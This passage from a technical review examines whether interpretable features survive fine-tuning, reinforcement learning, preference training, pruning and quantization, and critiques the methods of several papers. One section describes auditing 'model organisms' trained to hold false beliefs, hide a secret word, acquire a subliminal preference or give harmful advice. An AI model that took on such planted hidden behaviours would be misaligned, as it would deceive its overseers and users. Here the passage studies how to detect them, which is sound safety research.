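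Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested the argument on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each model. All the crosscoders they tried learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones. Their remedy, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, reserves part of the dictionary for each model and fixes the other model's directions there at zero. It learned exclusive concepts sooner and recovered more of them, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. But it usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts placed in a reserved part. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many. The method would be poorly suited to measuring how much of a base model survives, because some old features would be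 counted as new. They also compared models with different architectures, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, rather than a base model with its own chat version.

### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

The bias towards shared features matters most after narrow fine-tuning, which may change only a few features and those only slightly. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore train the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models as well as their activations. They set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and add a loss that only the other 80% can reduce:

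$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\big(\mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf{h}^{\text{start}}\big) - \sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{shared}} f_j\,\big(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{start}}\big)\Big\|^2 .$$

Here "ft" is the fine-tuned model and "start" is the starting model. To make the difference easier to detect, they also have each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then run both models on all the answers.

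They tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models trained to have a known odd behaviour. Some treated false claims about baking or a vote on abortion as true, one hid a secret word, one favoured cats after training on lists of numbers, and others gave harmful advice. For all ten, Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that changed the behaviour when strengthened or weakened. A crosscoder with designated shared features, the remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had proposed, succeeded on six. A BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both numbers).

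Kassem and colleagues say that the method has a low false-positive rate, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it finds relevant features. They examined the three features with the most extreme relative norms in each model organism, and in most cases only the top one had a systematic effect. They also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where it correctly found no features specific to either. This is an easy test, because the difference used as the target for the added loss is always zero when the models are identical. A harder test would use a copy with small random changes to its weights, or one fine-tuned on harmless text.

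The features Delta-Crosscoder finds also may not be new. In most of the model organisms, adding the same direction to the starting model made it show the behaviour too. For example, it agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it had correctly denied before. The effect was weaker for the cat-loving model organism, where the starting model expressed affection for animals in general. The later layers of the starting model could therefore already turn most of these directions into the behaviour. This is consistent with fine-tuning reusing existing features, but it doesn't show that the starting model ever produced these directions on its own.

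## Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning and preference training

The models compared so far differ in size and data as well as training method, so comparing them doesn't show whether some kinds of fine-tuning preserve more features than others. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this by training the same base models separately with SFT and reinforcement learning. They conclude that SFT quickly creates many specialised features, while reinforcement learning mostly keeps the base model's own. SFT probably does change the features more, but their method likely overstates how many are new.

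### Two kinds of training on the same problems

Shi and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B for one pass through about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote worked solutions, and the two smaller models learned to reproduce those that reached the right answer. For reinforcement learning, each model wrote eight solutions of its own per problem, and the reward depended only on the final answer. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes a solution more likely if it scores better than the model's other solutions to the same problem.

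These are some of the resulting accuracies, in percent:

| Model | MATH500 (mathematics) | CommonsenseQA | SciQ (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| after SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| after reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| after SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| after reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

Both methods greatly improved mathematics, but SFT did serious damage on some other tasks.

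Shi and colleagues attribute the differences solely to the training method, because both methods used the same problems. But SFT trained on another model's writing, while reinforcement learning trained on the model's own. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, was also 50 times as high for SFT (0.00005 compared with 0.000001), so with Adam, the usual optimiser, an SFT update could move a weight about 50 times as far. These settings are ordinary for each method, so the experiment is a fair comparison of two realistic training setups, but we can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from the training objective.

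### Features that belong to one model

For each fine-tuned model, Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder on its middle layer and the base model's. They scored each feature by the fine-tuned model's share of the total length of its two directions:

$$\text{NRN}_j = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}}\|_1}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|_1+\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}}\|_1} ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A shared feature scores about 0.5 and one that only the fine-tuned model has scores 1. At 0.8, the fine-tuned direction is four times as long as the base direction. This is slightly less strict than Minder and colleagues' cutoff for chat-only features, which corresponds to about 0.83 on this scale.

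Most features scored close to 0.5 after both kinds of training, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards 0 and 1. After SFT, a substantial number scored above 0.8, some of them close to 1. Others scored close to 0, which suggests that only the base model used them. After reinforcement learning, few features scored near 0 or 1. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern when they started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their histograms don't give counts, so exact numbers aren't available.

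Separate crosscoders can't show whether the SFT model and the reinforcement-learning model gained the same features, because each crosscoder has its own dictionary. Shi and colleagues therefore trained another crosscoder on all three models at once. It works like a two-model crosscoder, with an encoder and a decoder added for the third model. The Model Attribution Score then divides the feature among the models:

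$$\text{MAS}_m(j) = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{m}\|_1}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|_1+\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{SFT}}\|_1+\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{RL}}\|_1} .$$

Each feature has three scores, one per model, that add up to 1. A feature that all the models share equally scores a third for each. One that both kinds of fine-tuning added would score 0 for the base model and 0.5 for each fine-tuned model, and one specific to SFT would score close to 1 for the SFT model. In both Qwen models, far more features had high scores for SFT than for reinforcement learning.

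### How much of the SFT excess the training loss could create

All these crosscoders use the L1 penalty that produced many false chat-only features in Minder and colleagues' experiments. Shi and colleagues don't use latent scaling or a BatchTopK crosscoder to check for such features. Using the same crosscoder loss for both kinds of training doesn't remove the problem, because the penalty can make a feature that has only become stronger look exclusive to one model.

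Suppose a feature contributes 1.5 to the fine-tuned model's activation and a smaller amount to the base model's. With a penalty weight of 1, the lowest loss comes from reducing each contribution by 0.5, or to zero if it is smaller than that:

| True contribution in base model | Score from true contributions | Score with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
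| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

In this example, a feature that fine-tuning doubled in strength would score 0.8. One that it tripled would look entirely new, and one that it weakened to a third of its original strength would look lost. The penalty hardly affects features whose strength stays about the same. If SFT changes strengths more than reinforcement learning does, it will therefore produce more false exclusive features, at both ends of the distribution. The comparison would still rank the two methods correctly but would exaggerate the difference between them.

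Other choices may widen the gap further. Half of the 400 million tokens used to train the crosscoders came from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, which probably resemble the long solutions that the SFT models were trained to imitate. Features specific to SFT would then be active often enough for the crosscoder to learn them. The crosscoder's bias towards shared features, which Jiralerspong and Bricken also describe, makes small changes from reinforcement learning harder to find.

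Chen and colleagues found the same ordering in Qwen3-1.7B without a crosscoder, so the L1 penalty is unlikely to explain all of it. By their measure, which compares lists of feature pairs, the GRPO models were only 0.034 to 0.039 from the base model, while the SFT models were about 0.06 from it. Separate GRPO runs were about as far from each other as from the base model. The GRPO runs were longer (100 to 300 steps, compared with 29) and updated all the weights, whereas SFT trained only small added matrices. GRPO still improved accuracy on the training task, so a change too small for this method to detect can affect behaviour.

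### When the features change

Shi and colleagues also saved each model five times during training, trained a new crosscoder on each checkpoint, and listed the 50 features with the highest scores for the fine-tuned model. The SFT lists overlapped a lot from early in training, while the reinforcement learning lists had almost nothing in common from one checkpoint to the next until near the end. Shi and colleagues conclude that SFT settles on its features early, while reinforcement learning keeps reorganising them.

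The SFT result is plausible, but the other half of the conclusion doesn't follow. If nearly every feature scores close to 0.5, small errors in the crosscoder largely determine which features rank in the top 50, and a newly trained crosscoder will rank different ones there. We would expect almost no overlap even if the model had stopped changing. Shi and colleagues also say that feature numbers do not correspond across separately trained crosscoders, but they do not explain how they matched features across checkpoints.

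Du and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a single dictionary for all checkpoints, and they found a different pattern. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, about 86% of the total strengthening of features happened in the first 50 of 600 steps. That model had already been instruction-tuned and had less to learn about answering questions, so a base model might change more slowly. But the result shows that reinforcement learning can also make most of its changes early.

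### Switching the features behind generalisation on and off

To explain why training on mathematics helped with other subjects, Shi and colleagues took questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. On the last token of each question, they measured how much more active each feature was in the reinforcement-learning model. They kept a feature only if, on all five tasks, its increase was above 20% of the largest increase for that task. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

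They then set these features to zero in the reinforcement-learning model or to a fixed high value of 3.0 in the base model. They did not use LogiQA or PIQA to choose the features. The table gives the change in accuracy on the selected questions, in percentage points.

| Task | Accuracy from guessing | Zeroed, 4B | Zeroed, 7B | Amplified, 4B | Amplified, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
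| CommonsenseQA | 20% | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | 20–25% | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | 25% | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25% | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | 25% | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | 50% | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

The selection of questions makes these effects look more impressive than they are. The base model starts at 0% and the reinforcement-learning model at 100%, so any disturbance can only raise the base model's score and lower the other model's. If amplifying the features just made the base model guess, it would gain about 25 points on a four-option task and 50 on PIQA. Only half of the 14 gains are larger than guessing would give, and none of the larger gains are on LogiQA or PIQA. Shi and colleagues report no control in which they changed the same number of other features.

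The larger gains, such as 55.6 points on SciQ, suggest that some of these features help the base model answer, but they may not be features for reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, which is what guessing would give, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6%. The smaller model may have had trouble with the multiple-choice format rather than with the questions, and a feature that fixed this would help on every task. For Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning slightly lowered overall accuracy on CommonsenseQA, so the selected questions on that benchmark are not evidence of generalisation.

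Du and colleagues' results fit an explanation based on format. Reinforcement learning most strengthened the features for arithmetic operators, mathematical notation and the start of a new step, and it weakened features for the people, objects and units in a problem. When the answer had to be inside the requested tags, adding the strengthened directions to the starting model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy changed much less when answers were scored without regard to tags, and random directions did not have the same effect. Longer training modestly improved the mathematics itself, raising accuracy without regard to tags from 30.0% to 40.8%.

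### The most frequent features after reinforcement learning

In *SAEPO*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a frozen SAE, which avoids the problems of crosscoders, to measure overlap after reinforcement learning. They trained the SAE, which has 65,536 features, on layer 21 of Qwen3-1.7B-Base using ordinary web text. They then ran the model on the same mathematics and code solutions before and after reinforcement learning, and listed the 1,000 most often active features each time.

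| Text | Model | Cosine between activation and reconstruction | Top 1,000 features retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Base | 0.957 | |
| Mathematics | after GRPO with SAEPO | 0.932 | 94.3% |
| Mathematics | after GSPO with SAEPO | 0.940 | 94.8% |
| Code | Base | 0.952 | |
| Code | after GRPO with SAEPO | 0.945 | 96.6% |
| Code | after GSPO with SAEPO | 0.949 | 97.1% |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO that weights whole answers instead of single tokens. The learning rate was ten times as high as in Shi and colleagues' reinforcement learning, so unusually small updates alone do not explain the high overlap. But a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, which Shi and colleagues did not use, may have helped preserve the features.

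Only 29 to 57 features left the top 1,000, but this measure can miss large changes. A feature that is active on 5% of tokens before training and on a completely different 5% afterwards still counts as retained. So does one that becomes twice as strong on the same tokens. The top 1,000 are also only 1.5% of the dictionary, and specialised features are likely to be among the rarer ones. Du and colleagues' Jaccard overlap for individual inputs, which fell to 0.716 during reinforcement learning, does detect changes in where features are active. The models and SAEs differ, but the two results are compatible, because most common features can stay common while many individual tokens activate different ones.

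Counting old features can't reveal new directions either, but the reconstruction scores may hint at them. On mathematics, the cosine fell from 0.957 to 0.932 with GRPO. The share of squared length that a reconstruction misses is roughly one minus the squared cosine, so it rose from about 8% to 13%. New directions could be the cause, but reconstruction error alone can't show this.

Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the measurement after ordinary GRPO or SFT. Their own method, SAEPO, gives more credit to tokens whose SAE features resemble those in the model's correct solutions. They therefore used the SAE both to guide the training and to assess it, and guiding the training might have helped keep the SAE's features in use. The overlap is good evidence that the common features can survive reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that they survive it better than SFT.

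### Preference training

Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards answers that a program can verify. Preference training rewards whatever judges like, which may include tone, length and refusals, so it could easily change different features. There is little feature-level evidence on preference training, especially on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually apply RLHF after supervised fine-tuning, so comparing a base model with its finished chat model can't separate the effects of the two.

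According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Lee et al. (2024) found that DPO made a model less toxic by bypassing the directions responsible for toxicity rather than removing them. If so, a comparison of directions would show the old features intact even though the model's behaviour had changed. Chen and colleagues also cite Zhang et al. (2025), who found that reinforcement learning made activations stronger and more diverse, but that DPO did not follow this trend.

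Chen and colleagues compared DPO with SFT in Qwen3-1.7B. After 29 steps, four DPO models were at a distance of 0.032 to 0.036 from the base model, much closer to it than the SFT models were. The distance was about the same after 12 and 60 steps, and barely larger than the distance between DPO runs with different seeds. Recomputing the list of feature pairs on a different type of GPU changed it by about as much as a new seed did, so this method can't detect much smaller changes. The DPO learning rate was also a tenth of the SFT learning rate. The training data concerned function calling, so the experiment tests the DPO algorithm more than it tests training on human preferences.

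Tulu 3, a public series of models that starts from Llama 3.1 8B, includes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Chen and colleagues report the overlap between consecutive models, which gives these distances:

| Models compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Base and SFT | 0.331 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.204 |
| DPO and reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.042 |
| DPO and reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.094 |
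| The two reinforcement-learning models | 0.097 |

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is an older algorithm from which GRPO derives. Here DPO changed the features less than SFT did, but at least twice as much as either reinforcement-learning step, so results from mathematics training may not carry over to preference training. The order may differ elsewhere, because the comparison used one model per stage and the stages differed in data and training length.

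Studies of weights, in contrast, find that DPO resembles reinforcement learning more than SFT. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared public models before and after each stage of training. SFT left 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning left 86% unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The paper also reports sparse updates for DPO. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, so when both answers begin with the same words, the effects of those words on the weights cancel. In models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in DPO's gradient vectors were near zero, compared with 4 to 20% for SFT.

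Low learning rates may explain part of the difference between the released models. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001. At Shi and colleagues' learning rate for reinforcement learning, such a weight would need roughly 60 updates in the same direction before its saved value changed, compared with about two at their SFT rate. The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to how many features changed, because altering a few weights in an early layer can affect activations throughout the later layers.

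*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) does preference training by training an adapter to steer SAE features. It uses a public preference dataset and SimPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model. This approach can test whether existing features are enough to satisfy the judges, but not whether ordinary DPO, which can change the model's weights, relies on the same features.

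## Pruning, compression and noise: changing the weights by a known amount

Nobody directly chooses how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights. The distance depends on the learning rate, the data and the number of steps, and it varies enormously. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured the size of the weight change $\Delta W$ relative to the weights $W$,

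$$r = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W\|_F} ,$$

and found values from 1% to 13% in seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. In OLMo 2 1B, SFT changed the weights by 9.8%, while DPO and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than 0.5%. Versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for code or mathematics had changed by about as much as the weights themselves.

If SFT changes more features than reinforcement learning does, the reason may simply be that it moves the weights further. Comparing one base model with one fine-tuned model measures overlap at only one distance, so it can't show whether overlap declines steadily as the weights move or stays high and then drops sharply. To find out, researchers have to set the size of the weight change themselves and keep everything else the same.

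Pruning does this by setting a chosen share of the weights to zero. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. If the weights follow a bell curve, removing a share $s$ of them changes the weights by

$$r = \sqrt{s - 2t\,\varphi(t)} ,$$

where $t$ is the cutoff in standard deviations and $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve there. Pruning 20%, 30% and 50% of the weights then gives relative changes of about 7%, 12% and 27%. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore covers roughly the same distances as magnitude pruning of up to about 30%.

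### Feature survival in pruned models

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, pruned Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at levels from 20% to 60%, without retraining. They used magnitude pruning and Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row of the matrix.

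They trained TopK SAEs on a middle layer of each original and pruned model. A feature from the original model counted as surviving if it and a feature in the pruned model's SAE were each other's nearest neighbours, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table also gives perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 64 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 64 tokens.

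| Model (perplexity before pruning) | Weights removed | Survival, magnitude | Survival, Wanda | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (64) | 20% | 73.2% | 83.9% | 94 | 286 |
| | 30% | 52.1% | 66.9% | 333 | 822 |
| | 50% | | 30.6% | over 1,000,000 | 34,020 |
| | 60% | 1.2% | 17.3% | over 1,000,000 | 110,751 |
| Gemma 2 2B (410) | 30% | 21.3% | 79.4% | 2,359 | 489 |
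| Llama 3.2 1B (18) | 50% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 2,583 | 53 |

Fewer features survived as pruning increased, and Wanda preserved more of them at every level. The paper reports that Wanda also consistently gave better perplexity, but its figures for Gemma 3 contradict this at 20% and 30% pruning, where Wanda gave worse perplexity even though it preserved more features.

The paper's seed baseline is strangely low. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds shared only 1.1% to 3.9% of their features, whereas Paulo and Belrose found 42% in Pythia with a stricter test. Borobia and colleagues take the gap between this baseline and the survival rates as confirmation that they are measuring the effects of pruning. But an SAE trained on a pruned model should not match the original SAE about twenty times better than a second SAE trained on the unpruned model does.

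The likely explanation is that the original and pruned models' SAEs started from the same seed. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference for all comparisons between conditions, and a shared starting point can make two dictionaries match regardless of how pruning changed the model. They also trained their SAEs on only 1.5 million tokens, while Paulo and Belrose used eight billion. The absolute survival rates are therefore probably much too high. Their decline is more informative, because the starting point was presumably the same at every level of pruning.

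A shared starting point could also explain why the most frequently active features are the least likely to survive, which the paper calls its most striking finding. After 30% magnitude pruning of Gemma 3, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features rely on heavily shared weights, while rare ones rely on more specialised weights that pruning is less likely to disrupt.

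But in a TopK SAE, a rarely active feature also receives few training updates, so it would stay closer to its starting direction and match more easily. Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs with different seeds and found instead that rarer features were less likely to recur. Using different seeds for the original model's SAE and the pruned model's SAE would separate the two explanations.

Borobia and colleagues also report that surviving features are no more important to the model's output than the others. In the original Gemma 3, zeroing one of the best-matched features changed the output by an average KL divergence of 0.695, compared with 0.696 for one of the worst-matched. However, they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction each time and compared the result with the untouched model. Nearly all of this divergence is probably reconstruction error, which would hide the effect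 of any single feature.

### Frozen autoencoders on pruned models

A frozen SAE doesn't depend on matching two dictionaries, so the shared seed is no problem here. Borobia and colleagues applied Google DeepMind's public SAEs to the two Gemma models:

| Pruning | Gemma 3 1B, FVU | L0 | Gemma 2 2B, FVU | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 0.267 | 89.4 |
| Magnitude, 30% | 0.024 | 10.0 | 0.369 | 52.9 |
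| Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | 0.533 | 57.9 |
| Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 10.4 | 0.283 | 93.1 |
| Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 0.373 | 111.9 |

They conclude that researchers can keep using existing SAEs on Wanda-pruned models, at least up to moderate pruning. The evidence for Gemma 3 is much weaker than it looks. Its perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020 after 50% Wanda pruning, yet the SAE still explained 97.6% of the variance. The model could no longer predict text, so good reconstruction doesn't show that its features still worked.

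A few dominant directions probably account for most of the variance that this SAE explains. With about 11 active features, it left only 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the unpruned model. Borobia and colleagues rescaled every coordinate to the same variance before training their SAEs, and those SAEs left 36.7% unexplained even with 64 active features. If pruning preserves the dominant directions, FVU will stay low even when pruning destroys much of the finer structure.

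Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, made the comparison that the frozen-SAE test needs. They pruned GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B by 50% with Wanda and trained new SAEs on the pruned models. They also tried a shortcut, which was to prune the original SAE itself by setting some of its encoder and decoder weights to zero. All four SAEs in the table ran on the pruned Gemma model at layer 12:

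| Measure | Original SAE | Original, 25% pruned | Original, 50% pruned | New SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, attention output | 80.2% | 79.3% | 72.7% | 85.9% |
| Explained variance, feedforward output | 63.1% | 63.3% | 53.9% | 75.0% |
| Explained variance, residual stream | 86.7% | 86.7% | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| Loss increase, residual stream | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

On the residual stream, the original SAE explained only 1.6 percentage points less variance than the new one, but it raised loss less. On the outputs of the two sub-layers, it explained six and twelve points less variance. Errors specific to one sub-layer may matter less in the residual stream.

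The new SAE may have had less training or poorer settings than the original, in which case the comparison makes the original look better than it should. Gupte and colleagues also tested whether an SAE can change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others. With SAEs on the feedforward output, the new one scored 0.19 for a city's country and the original scored 0.55. Training on the right model seems unlikely to make an SAE so much worse.

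Using the original SAE unchanged on a pruned model works about as well as pruning the SAE too. Gupte and colleagues conclude that pruning the original SAE is a practical alternative to training a new one, but pruning 25% of the SAE's weights left its quality about the same, and pruning 50% made it worse. In GPT-2, they could remove up to about 90% of the SAE's weights with only a slight rise in reconstruction error on the feedforward output and residual stream. Pruning could therefore make the SAE smaller, but there is little sign that it adapts the SAE to the pruned model.

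Gupte and colleagues' pruned Gemma 2 model had a loss of 3.125, which is a perplexity of about 23. Borobia and colleagues report a perplexity of 904 for the same model with the same method and level of pruning, and 410 even before pruning. They attribute the high starting value partly to short passages, but a gap this large makes their Gemma 2 measurements doubtful in general.

Developers also compress models by quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer bits. According to the summary in *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), quantization weakens SAE features gradually, and most features that don't survive are blurred rather than destroyed. The summary also reports that perplexity can miss the damage entirely, and *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title.

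### Equal distances, unequal damage

Magnitude pruning zeroes the smallest weights, so it changes the weights less than any other way of zeroing the same share. Wanda changes them more, yet it preserved more features and left frozen SAEs more accurate, so the damage evidently depends on more than the size of the change.

For a small change to the weights, the change in an activation $\mathbf{h}$ is approximately

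$$\Delta\mathbf{h} \approx \sum_\ell J_\ell\,\Delta W_\ell\,\mathbf{x}_\ell ,$$

where $\ell$ runs over the earlier weight matrices, $\mathbf{x}_\ell$ is the input to each one, and $J_\ell$ describes how strongly $\mathbf{h}$ responds to its output. The same $\Delta W_\ell$ can have a large effect if it acts on directions in which the inputs are strong, and none if it acts only on directions that the inputs never use. The effect also depends on which outputs the later computation amplifies.

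For example, suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 10 and a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight, which changes the output by $0.1\times10=1$. Wanda removes the second, which changes the output by $0.5\times1=0.5$, even though the weight change is five times as large.

A random change has no preferred direction. For an input with $n$ dimensions, its average effect is

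$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W\,\mathbf{x}\|^2 = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2\,\|\mathbf{x}\|^2}{n} .$$

A weight change of the same size as the random one, but aligned entirely with a single 1,000-dimensional input, would move the output for that input about 32 times as far ($\sqrt{1000}$). It would have no effect on the output for perpendicular inputs, whereas the random change slightly shifts the output for every input.

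Altaf compared a real update, the difference between Qwen3-0.6B and its base model, with random updates added to the same base model. The random updates matched the real one in size, matrix by matrix. One kind was plain Gaussian noise. The other had the same singular values as the real update, so it was just as concentrated in a few directions, but the directions were random.

| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
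|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | 18.1 |
| Base with Gaussian update | 4.1–4.8% | 33.1 |
| Base with real singular values, random directions | 5.8% | 33.1 |
| Base with real update (the instruct model) | 64.5% | 50.1 |

The random updates destroyed the model's ability to solve mathematics problems, while the real update slightly improved it. Copying the singular values made almost no difference, so the improvement must come from the real update's particular directions. But the real update also raised perplexity more than random noise did, so which change looks more damaging depends on the measure. Altaf tested this on one model and one mathematics benchmark.

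Two models can learn different things even when their weight updates have similar sizes and directions. Altaf trained one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO on real preferences and another on the same pairs with half the labels swapped. The two updates had the same size, and their main directions overlapped about as much as those of two normal runs with different seeds. But the first model preferred the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs, while the second did so in 51%, about chance.

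The three kinds of change should also affect SAE features differently. Random noise spreads the activation change over all directions. An SAE with a few dozen active features can reconstruct little of that change, so most of it should add to the FVU. Fine-tuning moves activations partly along directions that the SAE already has, as Galichin and colleagues found, so more of its effect should appear as changes in which features are active. Pruning removes part of each matrix's contribution, which may weaken some features until they no longer pass their thresholds. This would fit the result that L0 fell from 89.4 to 52.9 after 30% magnitude pruning of Gemma 2, although L0 rose under Wanda.

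This remains a prediction for random weight noise, because no one seems to have published measurements of SAE features in a model with noise added to its weights. In the closest experiment, which measured only perplexity, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, 2025) pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added Gaussian noise of a set size to the weights.

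More noise did more damage, and noise of the same size did more damage to models pretrained for longer. Springer and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. If features behave like perplexity, no single curve of overlap against distance can hold for all models, and results from lightly trained models will make features look more robust than they are in models pretrained for longer.

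Distance seems to be a better guide when measured in the activations. Yeung repeated his frozen-SAE test with several ways of compressing activations, and the distance between the original and compressed activations ranked the methods almost as well as the correlation between their features did. But when he retrained SAEs on the compressed activations, he found no clear scale for how many features remained. In every setting he tested, simple rounding to four bits lost more features than changing the seed did, but standardising each coordinate before rounding lost fewer than a new seed did, at the same file size.

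### Partway between base and fine-tuned weights

Interpolation keeps the direction of a real fine-tuning update and changes only its size:

$$W_\alpha = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\Delta W .$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the base model, $\alpha=1$ gives the fine-tuned model, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond fine-tuning. Altaf didn't measure features, but found that shrinking Qwen3-0.6B's update to about three quarters of its size raised accuracy on GSM8K from 62.3% to 65.8%. Accuracy on a harder science benchmark fell from 25.9% to 22.9%, though the uncertainty range just includes no change.

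Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, did measure features, but only at one point between two fine-tuned models, rather than between a base model and its fine-tuned version. They trained a one-layer model on English and Python, fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on children's stories, and merged the two by moving 58% of the way from the Lua weights to the story weights along a curved path. They then trained an SAE on each of the four models and counted a feature as persisting if its activity correlated above 0.8 with that of a feature in the next model.

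Only 959 of the base model's features persisted into either fine-tuned model, about 6% of a dictionary of 16,384. The merged model had 1,210 features that also appeared in one of the fine-tuned models. Of these, 481 were already in the base model and 729 first appeared during fine-tuning. Horn and Elliott give no seed baseline, and the SAEs were trained on different mixtures of text. Many of the missing features may therefore be ones that the next SAE happened not to learn.

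Work on activations suggests what the full curve might look like. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) found that when the weights of some pairs of networks are interpolated, the resulting activations at each layer point in nearly the same direction as the interpolation of the two networks' own activations. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports a stronger result for two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on different tasks, where the activations approximately equal that interpolation.

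Suppose this also holds between a base model and its fine-tuned version, so that the activation moves in a straight line, $\mathbf{x}_\alpha = \mathbf{x}_0 + \alpha\boldsymbol{\delta}$. If a frozen SAE misses a fixed share of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, and this error is unrelated to the error it already made on the base model, then

$$\text{FVU}_\alpha \approx \text{FVU}_0 + c\,\alpha^2 .$$

If full fine-tuning raises FVU by eight percentage points, half the update would raise it by only two, and extrapolating to $\alpha=1.5$ would raise it by 18. The overlap of active features should fall sooner. For small $\alpha$, the number of features that cross their thresholds grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so half the update would cause about half the turnover. A frozen SAE's reconstruction could therefore look almost perfect even after many features near their thresholds had switched on or off.

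Nobody appears to have run the same SAE on models along such a line, so the real curves for interpolation and extrapolation are unknown. This test would need no new training if both models and an SAE already exist.

### Weight distance across many fine-tuned models

The last design would take many fine-tuned versions of one model and plot how well a frozen SAE transfers to each version against that version's weight distance from the original. That plot also seems to be missing. The closest substitute is work on forgetting, which is how much worse a model gets at old tasks when it learns a new one.

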